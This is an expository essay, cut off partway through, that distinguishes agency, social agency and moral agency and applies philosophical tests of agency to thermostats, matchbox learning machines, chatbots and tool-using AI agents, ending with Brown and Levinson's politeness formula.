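# Agency, social agency and moral agency: how to tell them apart and why it matters for AI

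## What the three terms mean

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, social scientists and engineers also speak of social agency, the capacity to act towards others as others, and moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons and to answer for what one does. A pet dog shows how these differ. A dog that steals a sausage from the kitchen table is acting, since it notices the food, goes after it and gets it. A dog that sits by the table and whines wants the same sausage but tries to get it by asking a person. She may scold the first dog and feed the second, but she won't judge either dog as she would an adult guest who stole the food, because the guest knew it was hers and could have left it alone.

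Arguments about AI systems often start from one of these capacities and end with another. For example, someone may call a system an agent because it books flights and runs code, then conclude that it deserves blame when something goes wrong, or that people owe it something. Checking these inferences requires defining the terms first.

### Agents, social agents, moral agents

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something and is not merely moved by them. A dust particle pushed around a room by draughts isn't pursuing anything, even if its path looks purposeful, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses it as an example of something that is not an agent. Philosophers disagree about what pursuing something requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, anything that changes something else is an agent in the broadest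 sense, so agents are "virtually everywhere". Most philosophers use "agency" much more narrowly to mean the performance of intentional actions, though some also accept simpler kinds.

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, counts dogs and people as agents because they perform acts, but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, makes the same distinction between things a single person does. John performs an action when he drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes that milk will quench his thirst, whereas blinking because sand has got into his eye is mere behaviour.

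A social agent is an agent that can act towards others as others, for example by requesting, insulting, promising or cooperating. Merely affecting people is not enough. A dog that knocks over a visitor while chasing a ball affects the visitor without addressing him.

*A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) counted at least 45 papers that used "social agency" or "social agent" at a single conference series between 2011 and 2020, and found that researchers often left the terms undefined. It proposes that a social agent is any agent capable of social action, and that a social action is one that threatens or affirms somebody's face. "Face" comes from politeness theory and means a person's public self-image together with their claim not to be imposed upon. A request imposes a little, an insult damages the self-image, and a compliment supports it. The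 paper also discusses a stricter rival account by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which the actor must have a goal and act on beliefs about how the action will serve it. An observer could identify a social action from outward behaviour alone under Jackson and Williams's definition, but not under Castelfranchi's.

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and others can fairly hold it responsible. Brey's example is someone who finds a wallet, thinks about what to do, concludes that it should go to the police, and hands it in. He lists three features that the standard definitions agree on: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. "Expect" here means "demand", since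 everyone knows that people often fail to meet these standards. Himma states the conditions as the capacities to choose one's acts freely and to know right from wrong.

### The claim about how they are related

The claim to test is that agency is necessary for both social agency and moral agency but sufficient for neither. A condition is necessary for something if that thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself. Holding a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but not sufficient, since most ticket holders lose.

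The first half of the claim is false only if some social agent or moral agent is not an agent at all. Two examples are enough to establish the second half: an agent that cannot act towards anybody, and an agent that cannot act on moral reasons. On the common view, dogs are an example of the latter. Himma counts them as agents, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers generally take non-human animals and very young children to lack the powers that responsibility requires.

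Many writers make the first half of the claim true by definition. Himma states that only an agent can be a moral agent, Brey calls a moral agent a special kind of agent, and Jackson and Williams define a social agent as an agent with something added. Definitions like these rule out counterexamples, so a critic has to argue that the definition itself is bad. Jackson and Williams use a separate term, "social actor", for something that interacts with people and takes social actions but fails their other conditions for agency. A talking toy with a fixed stock of compliments might be one. Anyone who would call the toy a social agent is using a looser definition, under which the first half of the claim may well be false.

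Neither half says anything about whether a social agent must be a moral one, or a moral agent a social one.

### A newborn, a company and a storm

Four other ideas sit close enough to moral agency for people to mistake them for it.

A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong or benefit, and that counts morally for its own sake. A newborn is a clear example, because its parents wrong it if they neglect it, but it cannot wrong them. "Agent" and "patient" name the doer and the receiver of an action, and most adults are both. A being can therefore lack moral agency entirely and still have strong claims on how others treat it.

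A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a newborn or a company. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates this status from legal agency, which is a legal person's ability to create, alter or end rights and duties through its actions. Newborns are legal persons without full legal agency, since they hold rights but cannot sign a contract. A company has both the status and the ability, so it can own property, enter into contracts and go to court in its own name.

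A company's legal agency doesn't show that it can recognise a moral reason. Fourie classes the legal agency of companies as conventional and their moral agency as contested. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether companies are moral agents, and legal status hasn't helped them settle it, because a statute can make something a legal person but can't give it the capacity to understand why cheating is wrong.

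*Responsibility for a particular act* is narrower than moral agency. To be responsible for an act is to be the proper target of blame, praise or a demand for an answer over it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility, a woman flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She is a moral agent, yet it is doubtful that she deserves blame for the explosion. Moral agency makes her a candidate for responsibility, but whether she is responsible depends on the facts of the case. The entry also sets aside the use of "responsibility" to mean an obligation, as when someone says that a country "has a responsibility" to help its neighbour.

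*Causing harm*, finally, requires no agency. When a storm tears off a roof, people say that the storm was responsible for the damage, meaning that it was the cause. The storm was not trying to do anything, and nobody can demand an explanation from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the word "agent" to an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant "a force capable of acting on matter", a definition that would include a storm. Chemists still speak of cleaning agents in much this sense, so the word "agent" alone in a technical paper does not necessarily imply purpose.

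### Levels of abstraction

Whether something seems to be an agent also depends on what the observer knows about it. Jackson and Williams discuss SnackBot, a robot with a humanlike form that delivered snacks to people over several months. SnackBot drove itself, but a remote human operator picked its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and chose what it would say from a set of scripts. Someone who had ordered a snack saw a machine that came to the door, complimented the choice of snack and apologised for being late. An engineer on the project knew that a person was directing these actions.

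Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, supply the vocabulary for such cases. A level of abstraction is the set of features of a system that an observer takes into account. They hold that the question "is this an agent?" has no answer until someone has fixed the level. Jackson and Williams apply the idea to robots and pick out three levels at which people are likely to stand:

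- At the *user's level* the observer takes in only what the robot looks like, does and says. Here SnackBot is a social agent.
- At the *architecture level* the observer also knows which parts make up the whole system, including any human operator, without knowing how each part works inside. A remote-controlled robot is not an agent in its own right at this level, though one that did its own computing might be.
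- At the *developer's level* the observer knows the algorithms too. SnackBot is no agent here, although the robot and its operator taken together might count as a social agent, since the operator is one.

On their view, SnackBot would still not count as an agent at the developer's level, even without its operator, because fixed rules would produce everything it did. This conclusion depends on a demanding condition for agency, that the system can change its own rules of behaviour, which other definitions don't require.

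This helps identify disputes that only appear to be about agency. If the customer calls SnackBot an agent and the engineer denies it, they may share a definition and differ only in what they have been able to observe. Jackson and Williams likewise suggest that the common distinction between "perceived" and "actual" agency is a distinction between agency at the user's level and agency at the developer's.

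Some levels are better than others. Jackson and Williams see no use in discussing agency at a level where human beings are described purely as molecules obeying physical laws, since agency may then vanish from the world altogether. The choice of level matters a good deal for questions of blame. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises Floridi and Sanders for trying to turn systems into moral agents through the level at which they are viewed. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view with the designer's and argues that an artificial agent which cannot modify the table of rules controlling it is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. If SnackBot had insulted a customer, the customer's level would have been a poor one for working out whom to complain about, because the operator who picked the line is invisible there.

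### Wide and strict moral agency, and "human agency"

Floridi and Sanders also popularised a second, wide sense of "moral agent", which covers any agent that can cause moral good or harm, whether or not it has free will, mental states or responsibility. They propose setting a threshold on the observed features and calling an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If a program sets insulin doses and the threshold is the highest safe dose, one overdose would make the program evil in this sense, whether or not it understood anything. Floridi and Sanders also apply the term to animals and organisations. A storm can cause harm too, but it doesn't count as a moral agent because it isn't an agent.

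"Moral agency" without a qualifier means the strict sense, which Brey and Himma describe. Floridi and Sanders departed from it because they wanted to discuss the good and harm that software does without first settling whether software has a mind. Brey argues against extending the term to artifacts because doing so obscures important differences between them and human beings. He would call them "moral factors" instead.

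Either usage works if a writer keeps to it, but switching midway leads to bad arguments. For example, someone might argue that a dosing program is a moral agent because it harmed patients, that moral agents can deserve blame, and that the program can therefore deserve blame. The first step is true only in the wide sense of "moral agent", and the second only in the strict sense.

"Human agency" usually means people's power over their own lives. Chai and Railton have this in mind when they worry that people who hand their daily tasks to capable AI assistants may lose skills and come to doubt their own judgement. Such people would have less control over their lives, but they would still be agents, social agents and moral agents. "Social agency" also has a second meaning. Jackson and Williams report that some scholars of education use it for how much people care about improving society and how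 far they believe they can. This sense describes citizens' attitudes, so it doesn't apply to a delivery robot.

### The cases

Seven cases are useful for trying the definitions out, partly because ordinary intuition is firm about some of them and wavers over others.

| Case | What it does |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature that somebody has set |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Learns a map of the room by wandering through it, checks the dust from time to time, and starts or stops accordingly |
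| Dog | Takes food, begs for it, and reacts when its owner scolds it |
| Toddler | Grabs toys, asks for things, refuses things, and is still learning the rules of the house |
| Company | Owns property, makes contracts, and reaches decisions through its officers and procedures |
| Chatbot | A language model, that is, a program trained on large amounts of text, which answers prompts and does little else |
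| AI agent | A language model connected to tools and memory, which carries out tasks of many steps |

Chai and Railton illustrate the last of these with a cinema ticket. A system asked to find and buy one for a given evening may look up showings, read reviews, take account of the films its user has liked before, and make the purchase, without instructions for each step. Companies sell such systems as "AI agents", but a system in this product category may or may not be an agent in the sense defined above.

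For the chatbot and the AI agent, one also has to say where the system begins and ends. Both can use the same language model, so a conclusion about the model alone may not apply to the product built around it. The boundary can also be hard to find. Chai and Railton point out that the program driving an autonomous car runs partly in the cloud rather than wholly in the car.

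## Deciding whether something is an agent

Whether a thermostat or a chatbot acts "in pursuit of something" depends on what pursuit involves. Philosophers of action have usually said that it requires acting for reasons. Some biologists and cognitive scientists instead require a system that keeps itself in existence. Others require only internal states that represent and motivate, or patterns of change that an outsider can observe. These criteria are ordered from most to least demanding, but only roughly, because a system can pass a strict test and fail a looser one.

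### Acting for reasons

Elizabeth Anscombe, as Fourie summarises her, argued that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it as a request for the agent's reasons. A guest who is asked why she opened the window may give a reason, such as that the room was stuffy, but if she is asked why she sneezed, she can only name a cause, such as the pepper.

Donald Davidson analysed such a reason as a "pro-attitude" (a desire, an urge or some other leaning towards a kind of action) paired with a belief about the action. The guest wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will let some in. Together, this desire and belief make sense of what she does and cause her to do it. The same analysis applies to Brey's milk drinker.

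Davidson added that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) includes this condition in its account of the test. Suppose a waiter carrying soup wants to soak a rude customer and believes that tipping his tray would do it. The thought alarms him so much that his hands shake and the tray tips. His desire and belief caused the spill, but he didn't spill the soup intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the right way.

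The test's main attraction is that it clearly separates what a person does from what merely happens in her body. It also fits our practice of asking people, but not storms, to justify themselves. But Longin points out that people do most everyday things automatically, and that we credit children with actions even when they seem to lack the required mental states. A driver who brakes at a red light while thinking about dinner passes the test only if she can have beliefs and desires that she doesn't notice.

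Whether any AI system passes depends on what beliefs and desires are. Longin thinks none does. He holds that the states of current AI systems get their meaning from people, just as a map is about a city only because people made it so. He applies this to systems that follow hand-written rules, systems that learn, and combinations of the two.

Patrick Butlin argues that some AI systems do act for reasons, according to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*. His argument concerns "model-based" reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and a model-based system also represents which situations tend to follow from which actions and how valuable each situation is. Because it uses this information to choose, Butlin concludes that it acts on facts that count in favour of its actions. Dung is not convinced, since parts of the brain that control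 movement may also calculate outcomes without giving the person a reason she could recognise. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise in the light of evidence, and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether less sophisticated abilities would also be enough.

### The enactive test

Enactivism is a school of thought that explains minds through the way living things maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. Its test doesn't ask for reasons, so a bacterium can pass. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

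- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity by norms. On Fourie's summary, these norms come from what the system needs in order to go on existing.

The individuality condition excludes anything that counts as a single thing only because an observer treats it as one. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp, for example, make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, robots usually count as single things for similarly weak reasons: their parts are mechanically connected, and their designers judge whether the whole works. If every agent needed an observer to mark its boundary, that observer would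 need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water around it.

Asymmetry is harder to define. Whether a system supplies the energy for what it does is an unreliable test, because a gliding bird is plainly doing something when it steers with tiny movements of its wings, even though the wind carries it. A statistical test would check whether changes inside the system regularly come before changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues find this inadequate too, partly because the usual measures rest on assumptions that complex systems may violate. They are looking for a system that, as a whole, adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings.

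Together, the conditions describe a system that helps sustain itself by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues find that even very simple models of protocells, the chemical forerunners of living cells, meet these conditions, and they don't restrict agency to living organisms in principle. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, connects such self-maintaining chemistry to human autonomy.

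A strength of this test is that it explains where an agent's goals come from. A bacterium that fails to swim away from poison dies, but leaving dust on the floor does a robot vacuum cleaner no harm. A drawback is that the test excludes nearly every existing machine, however capable.

Longin argues that AI systems meet all three of the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues, because an observer can tell them apart from their surroundings by their hardware or software, because they spend computing resources on what they do, and because their programs give them goals, such as making fewer errors. His conclusion holds for a weaker test than the original, however. The individuality condition requires more than an observer's ability to pick out a system. Longin also argues that a system built to interact with its surroundings must be able to distinguish itself from them, but a doorbell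 interacts with visitors without doing so. He describes the norms in the third condition as ones that the system generates, which hardly fits a goal that a programmer wrote.

### List's test

According to Fourie, the philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states encoding how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. These two kinds of state resemble Davidson's belief and desire, but List's definition does not specify whether they are conscious or what they are made of. He allows for agents with biological, social or electronic "hardware".

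List counts suitably organised firms, courts and states as agents, because social scientists represent them as pursuing goals and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. The same reasoning helps with machines. Someone who plays against a chess program does better by treating it as trying to capture her queen than by thinking about its circuits.

Agency is hard to pin down because very little might count as representing or wanting. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature, a dial sets the target temperature, and a switch responds to the difference. On a generous reading, the strip represents, the dial motivates, and the thermostat is an agent. Dung tries to limit such readings by ascribing goals only where this helps to predict, understand or control what a system does. On this test, a pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking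 out any particular state. A thermostat does hold the room at a certain temperature, so this test alone doesn't exclude it. But Dung also requires that a system aim for its goal "in many different kinds of situation", and the thermostat encounters only one kind.

### Floridi and Sanders's test

The least demanding of the four tests depends only on how a system changes. Its criteria, set out in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A system's *state* is its condition at a given moment, such as "heating on", and a *transition rule* determines how it passes from one state to another. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change its transition rules.

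*The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) explains that the three criteria are needed to exclude earthquakes. If an agent were anything that affects its surroundings over time, an earthquake would qualify as well as a person. None of the criteria refers to a mind, so an observer can apply them without first settling what beliefs are.

Floridi applies the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to several things as they would appear in a video of about 30 seconds. A rock meets none of them. A pendulum is only autonomous, since it swings without anything prompting each change, and a postbox is only interactive. A person meets all three. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, so at this level of abstraction it is not an agent.

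Floridi gives the verdict on thermostats without the reasoning, but it is easy to supply. The heating comes on when the room cools, and it warms the room in turn, so the thermostat is interactive. It never switches without an outside prompt, so it is not autonomous. When somebody turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, the rule "switch on below 18" becomes "switch on below 21", which makes it adaptable. The same criteria give different answers when the observer takes other features into account:

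| What the observer takes into account | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, dial and heating | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dial and heating over a whole day, but not the temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, dial, heating and the mechanism inside | Yes | No | No | No |

An observer without a thermometer sees the heating go on and off for no apparent reason, and sees the pattern change after somebody turns the dial. An observer who can see the mechanism sees that the dial's position is part of the thermostat's state. All of the behaviour then follows from one unchanging rule, which is to switch on whenever the reading is below the setting.

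The thermostat becomes an agent for the observer who knows less about it, so a critic could complain that the test measures ignorance. Floridi answers that one has to choose a suitable level of abstraction first. This works well enough for the thermostat, since nobody who wanted to understand heating would leave out the temperature, but people disagree about which level is suitable for software.

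### Whether visible code removes agency

Floridi's main example is MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie described it in 1961. It has one matchbox for each of the 304 positions it can face on its turn, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the available moves. An operator finds the right box, draws a bead at random and makes that move. If MENACE loses the game, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. The beads for losing moves gradually run out, until MENACE never loses.

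Someone who watches MENACE play a single game sees it respond to its opponent and make its own unpredictable moves, but can't see it learn. To this observer, it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, in Floridi's terms. Someone who watches a long series of games sees its play improve, so to them it is also adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions no longer counts it as adaptable, because the instructions stay the same. They tell the operator to draw a bead from the matching box, then adjust the beads after the game. Only the number of beads changes, and that is part of the machine's state.

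Even with the boxes open, MENACE picks its moves at random, so an observer can't predict its play. It loses adaptability because a fixed rule governs how the beads change, and adding more randomness wouldn't restore its adaptability. The word "deterministic" is therefore slightly misleading when people say, as they sometimes do, that a deterministic program can't be an agent once its code is in view.

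Jackson and Williams extend the argument to deep neural networks, which learn by adjusting very large sets of numbers. The networks' developers often can't explain how these numbers lead to a particular answer. Jackson and Williams reply that the developers don't understand how the system's state produces its behaviour, but the rules of the program still don't change, so at the developer's level neural networks are no more adaptable than the matchboxes.

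But the argument may also apply to people. Floridi argues that if a system stopped being a moral agent as soon as someone found a level at which its designer accounted for its behaviour, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that no human being is a moral agent either. The same problem arises for agency in general. Learning changes the connections between brain cells. If fixed physical laws govern those changes, a complete description of a brain would contain unchanging rules and a changing state, just as the description of MENACE does.

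Jackson and Williams accept that people are adaptable, and they object to levels at which all agency vanishes, so the argument doesn't count against human agency. Yet they keep the developer's level for robots. A defender could say that this level is useful because engineers have a developer's knowledge of robots and nobody has that knowledge of a brain. But this difference in knowledge doesn't show that brains change their rules in some way that machines don't, and further research could remove it.

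The line between rule and state also depends partly on how one describes a system. Floridi notes that if a system stores its transition rules as part of its state, and the observer can see them there, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. Described this way, a program that rewrites its own instructions would be adaptable even when the observer can see its code.

The reply therefore works against anyone who takes human agency for granted but says that visible code proves a machine isn't an agent. It doesn't show that any machine is an agent. A critic can also point out that somebody wrote the operator's instructions for a purpose, while nobody wrote the brain's. That difference matters more for who is responsible for the behaviour than for whether the system adapts.

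### Profiles instead of a single verdict

All four tests give only a yes or a no, so very different systems can get the same answer. Longin objects that the reasons test excludes every AI system and the enactive test, as he reads it, includes every one, so neither distinguishes a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. He and several others prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree.

Dung grades it on five dimensions:

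- *Goal-directedness* starts with seeking out certain states and holding on to them when something disturbs them, as all living things do. At the high end, a system works out the value of each possible action from what it would lead to and how good that result would be. A creature of habit, by contrast, has only learned which actions tend to pay.
- *Autonomy* starts with being able to begin acting without anybody's prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in, and can acquire new goals. Dung's example is a cat.
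- *Efficacy* is missing if a person has to carry out everything the system suggests. It is low if a person supervises and corrects the system or if the system affects only a virtual world, and high if the system acts on the physical world unaided.
- *Planning* starts with having learned that one result is useful for reaching another, and rises with how far ahead the system can plan.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, as in the strictest test.

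The reasons test thus becomes one of five dimensions of agency. Dung also stresses that asking which of two systems has "more" agency may make no sense, since each may score higher on a different dimension. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on every dimension except efficacy and is still an agent.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose account Fourie describes, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They want to know how much oversight different kinds of AI systems need. Dung does not grade generality, but they have a reason to, because a system that handles many kinds of task raises different problems from one that does a single job.

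Chai and Railton list seven capacities that they see as working together. An agent represents its surroundings, itself and its options; has goals; estimates how good each option would be; chooses and acts; plans over time and monitors its progress; learns from the gap between what it expected and what happened; and does all this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities. A sponge larva has a little more, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself, though it can't plan. People have all seven and others, such as remembering particular events and regulating themselves by norms.

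These lists use the same words in different senses. Floridi counts MENACE as autonomous because its opponent's moves do not fully determine its own. But MENACE does nothing until somebody sets up a game, so it fails Dung's requirement for even minimal autonomy. Two writers can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

The following profiles describe three of the cases using Dung's five dimensions, plus learning (from Chai and Railton) and generality (from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel). They are based on typical products, and individual ones will differ.

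| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low: keeps dust below a certain level | Low: aims, at most, at producing suitable text | Higher: pursues a user's goal through sub-goals of its own |
| Autonomy | Low: starts by itself when dust builds up | Little or none: waits for a prompt | Needs an instruction, then works through many steps alone |
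| Efficacy | High, but only for cleaning floors | None unaided: a person must act on the text | Acts through tools, often under supervision |
| Planning | Little: follows a map of the room | Can write a plan but carries none of it out | Makes plans, carries them out and revises them |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed |
| Learning | Learns the layout of a room | Uses what a person tells it during a conversation | Can also keep notes for later tasks |
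| Generality | One task | Many subjects, but only text | Many kinds of task |

The vacuum cleaner rates higher than the chatbot on autonomy and efficacy, although the chatbot can discuss philosophy. Fluent conversation is therefore weak evidence of these aspects of agency, and a very limited machine can have some agency without being able to converse.

One drawback of profiles is that they don't determine where to draw the line between agents and non-agents. Many arguments and rules begin with "if something is an agent", so anyone who uses a profile in such an argument has to specify which dimensions matter and how much of each is required.

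### The dispute over language models

Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros have applied the enactive conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. The conditions lead to that conclusion because engineers decide where a model begins and ends, other people keep its computers running, and the model doesn't have to produce good answers to maintain itself, whereas a cell has to take in food.

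Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach the same verdict about current AI systems in general. They do so even though they start from Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, the most permissive of the four tests. They interpret these criteria enactively, so interactivity requires a body that perceives and moves, and adaptability requires ongoing learning through experience. On this reading ChatGPT is not an agent, though Floridi would accept a matchbox machine as one at the right level of abstraction.

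Formosa and colleagues mainly argue that these systems only appear to have goals, because designers specified in advance what the systems should optimise. They contrast this with a bacterium, which adjusts its course in order to survive. But the bacterium didn't choose its goal either; it got the goal from evolution and can't decide to pursue something else. If having a goal set from outside disqualified a system from being an agent, it would disqualify the bacterium too. A better version of the argument is that survival matters for the bacterium itself, whereas a chatbot has nothing comparable at stake in its answers. This is the enactive condition of normativity, and people who don't already accept it have little reason to be persuaded.

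Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and they treat this as a limit on how much agency the systems have. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, but she doesn't specify every turn, and the car couldn't work as a taxi if she had to. On their view, a system that forms its own sub-goals and plans has a good deal of agency, though it would have more if it could also revise its final goals.

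This doesn't make every language model much of an agent. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count programs that recognise handwritten digits or work out the shapes of proteins as agents, because such programs only predict and classify. A language model without tools is close to these programs, since it predicts text. Dung likewise holds that such a model lacks even minimal efficacy, because it can only give people information they may act on. The two camps are therefore closer on plain chatbots than they first seem, since one says a chatbot isn't an agent and the other scores it very low on two dimensions of agency.

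One could object to Dung that giving information is sometimes a way of acting. A doctor who advises a patient by phone has acted, even though the patient has to take the pills. Dung's dimension measures how much a system can do without other people's help, so a low score doesn't prove that the system does nothing.

In 2023, Floridi described large language models as having "agency without intelligence". Formosa and colleagues quote this in support of their own position, although, taken at face value, the phrase means that the models have agency. Floridi can say this consistently because his criteria for agency never required understanding. He agrees with Formosa and colleagues that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, but they disagree about whether an agent has to understand.

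A plain chatbot is not an agent on the enactive test. It also fails the reasons test if Longin is right about borrowed meaning, but the question stays open if beliefs can be purely functional states. Under List's definition, the answer depends on whether training gives a model anything that deserves to be called a motivational state. On Floridi and Sanders's test, a user can see the chatbot respond, and can see it change its behavior after she asks it to answer in French for the rest of the conversation. Its autonomy is doubtful because it does nothing until the next prompt. However, one might find some autonomy in the many steps by which it writes a long reply, so the answer depends on whether the observer looks at whole replies or single words.

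### Tools, memory and long tasks

Adding tools and memory to a language model changes the answers. Tools affect efficacy most. A system with a browser and a payment card can buy a film ticket rather than just recommend the film. Nobody has to read its text and act on it, so Dung's reason for denying efficacy to a plain language model no longer applies.

Formosa and colleagues object that language models are static and can't learn from experience as it happens. That is a fair description of a model whose parameters stay fixed during use, but it fits less well for a whole product with memory, such as one that records that a booking site rejected a card and tries a different card the next week. A user would say this system has adapted, while a developer would say the notes are part of its state and a fixed program reads them, so they play the same role as the beads in the matchboxes. Adding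 memory will therefore not change the mind of anyone who accepts the argument from visible code.

Long tasks are relevant to judging whether a system plans and whether it is goal-directed. Length alone proves neither, since a computer can spend weeks on a calculation without pursuing a goal. But more can go wrong in a task with many steps, such as when a page doesn't load, a command fails, or an early assumption turns out to be false. A system that notices these setbacks and finds another way to the same result keeps pursuing a goal despite disturbances, which is how Dung defines minimal goal-directedness.

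METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave this length as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

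The hours refer to a person's working time, so a system may finish much sooner. A success rate of one half is too low for work that people can't check. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only react to one prompt at a time. On the graded accounts, it is evidence that AI agents score much higher on planning than the systems of 2023 did. It also makes List's definition easier to apply, because it is hard to explain hours of successful work without mentioning what the system was trying to achieve.

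The measurements don't bear on the other two tests in the same way. METR sets the tasks, and a system loses nothing by abandoning one, so an enactivist can accept every figure and still deny that the system is an agent. A defender of the reasons test can also accept the figures and object that finishing a long task doesn't show whose reasons guided it.

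## Deciding whether an agent is a social agent

An agent can pursue goals without being a social agent. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, steers around its owner's feet just as it steers around the legs of a sofa. A social agent treats others as agents rather than as objects, but researchers disagree about what this requires.

Some computer scientists include social ability in the definition of an agent. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set out a "weak notion" of an agent. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) summarises this as an artefact with autonomy, some form of social ability, reactivity and proactiveness. "Social ability" here means roughly that a program can exchange messages with other programs or with people, as two programs do when they send each other share prices. By this definition, every agent is social to some degree, and a vacuum cleaner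 that communicates with nobody isn't an agent.

Robotics researchers have been no more consistent. Among the studies that Jackson and Williams reviewed, one measured a robot's social agency by how trustworthy, intelligent and intentional people found it, and another by where people looked. Ghazali and colleagues defined social agency as the degree to which people perceive a social agent as capable of humanlike social behaviour, then measured it by asking whether the robot seemed "real" and "like a living creature". Jackson and Williams object that this definition is circular, because it uses "social agent" to define social agency. The measure is also doubtful, because a realistic robot lizard could seem alive without interacting with anyone. Pollini went further and argued that people can temporarily turn dolls, axes and even houses into social agents by imagining them as such. Jackson and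 Williams reject this because an axe can't respond to what a person does.

One more exact test is how a system affects people's face (their public self-image). Another is whether it has goals about other minds, and a third is whether it can act jointly with a partner.

### Effects on face

Jackson and Williams decide whether a system is a social agent by asking whether it can threaten or affirm an addressee's face. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose theory they use, divide face into *positive face* (the self-image and the wish that others approve of it) and *negative face* (the claim not to be imposed upon). Requests, reminders, offers and advice threaten negative face because they put some pressure on the hearer, while criticism, boasting and disagreement threaten positive face. One remark can have several of these effects at once. For example, speaking to a stranger slightly affirms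 his positive face by treating him as worth talking to, but also slightly threatens his negative face by taking up a little of his time.

Brown and Levinson expressed the weight of a face-threatening act as a sum:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

S is the speaker and H is the hearer. D is the social distance between them, and P is the power that the hearer has over the speaker. R is the size of the imposition by the standards of the culture and the situation. For a request, R includes the time and resources the hearer would have to give. For a criticism, R depends on the gap between how the hearer wants to be seen and how the criticism presents him.

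Suppose Ana politely asks her colleague Ben to lend her his laptop for an hour. On another day, she tells him in front of the whole team that his work is careless. The numbers below are invented, with each part scored from 0 to 10.

| Act | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana politely asks Ben for his laptop | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Ana rebukes Ben in front of the team | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Ana politely asks the head of the company for a laptop | 7 | 8 | 3 | 18 |

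The first two rows both involve Ana and Ben, so D and P don't change, and the rebuke weighs more only because R is larger. In the last row, a small request outweighs the rebuke because Ana hardly knows the head of the company, who could also dismiss her. The formula has no term for politeness because it measures the weight of the act, and polite wording is a way of softening the act.

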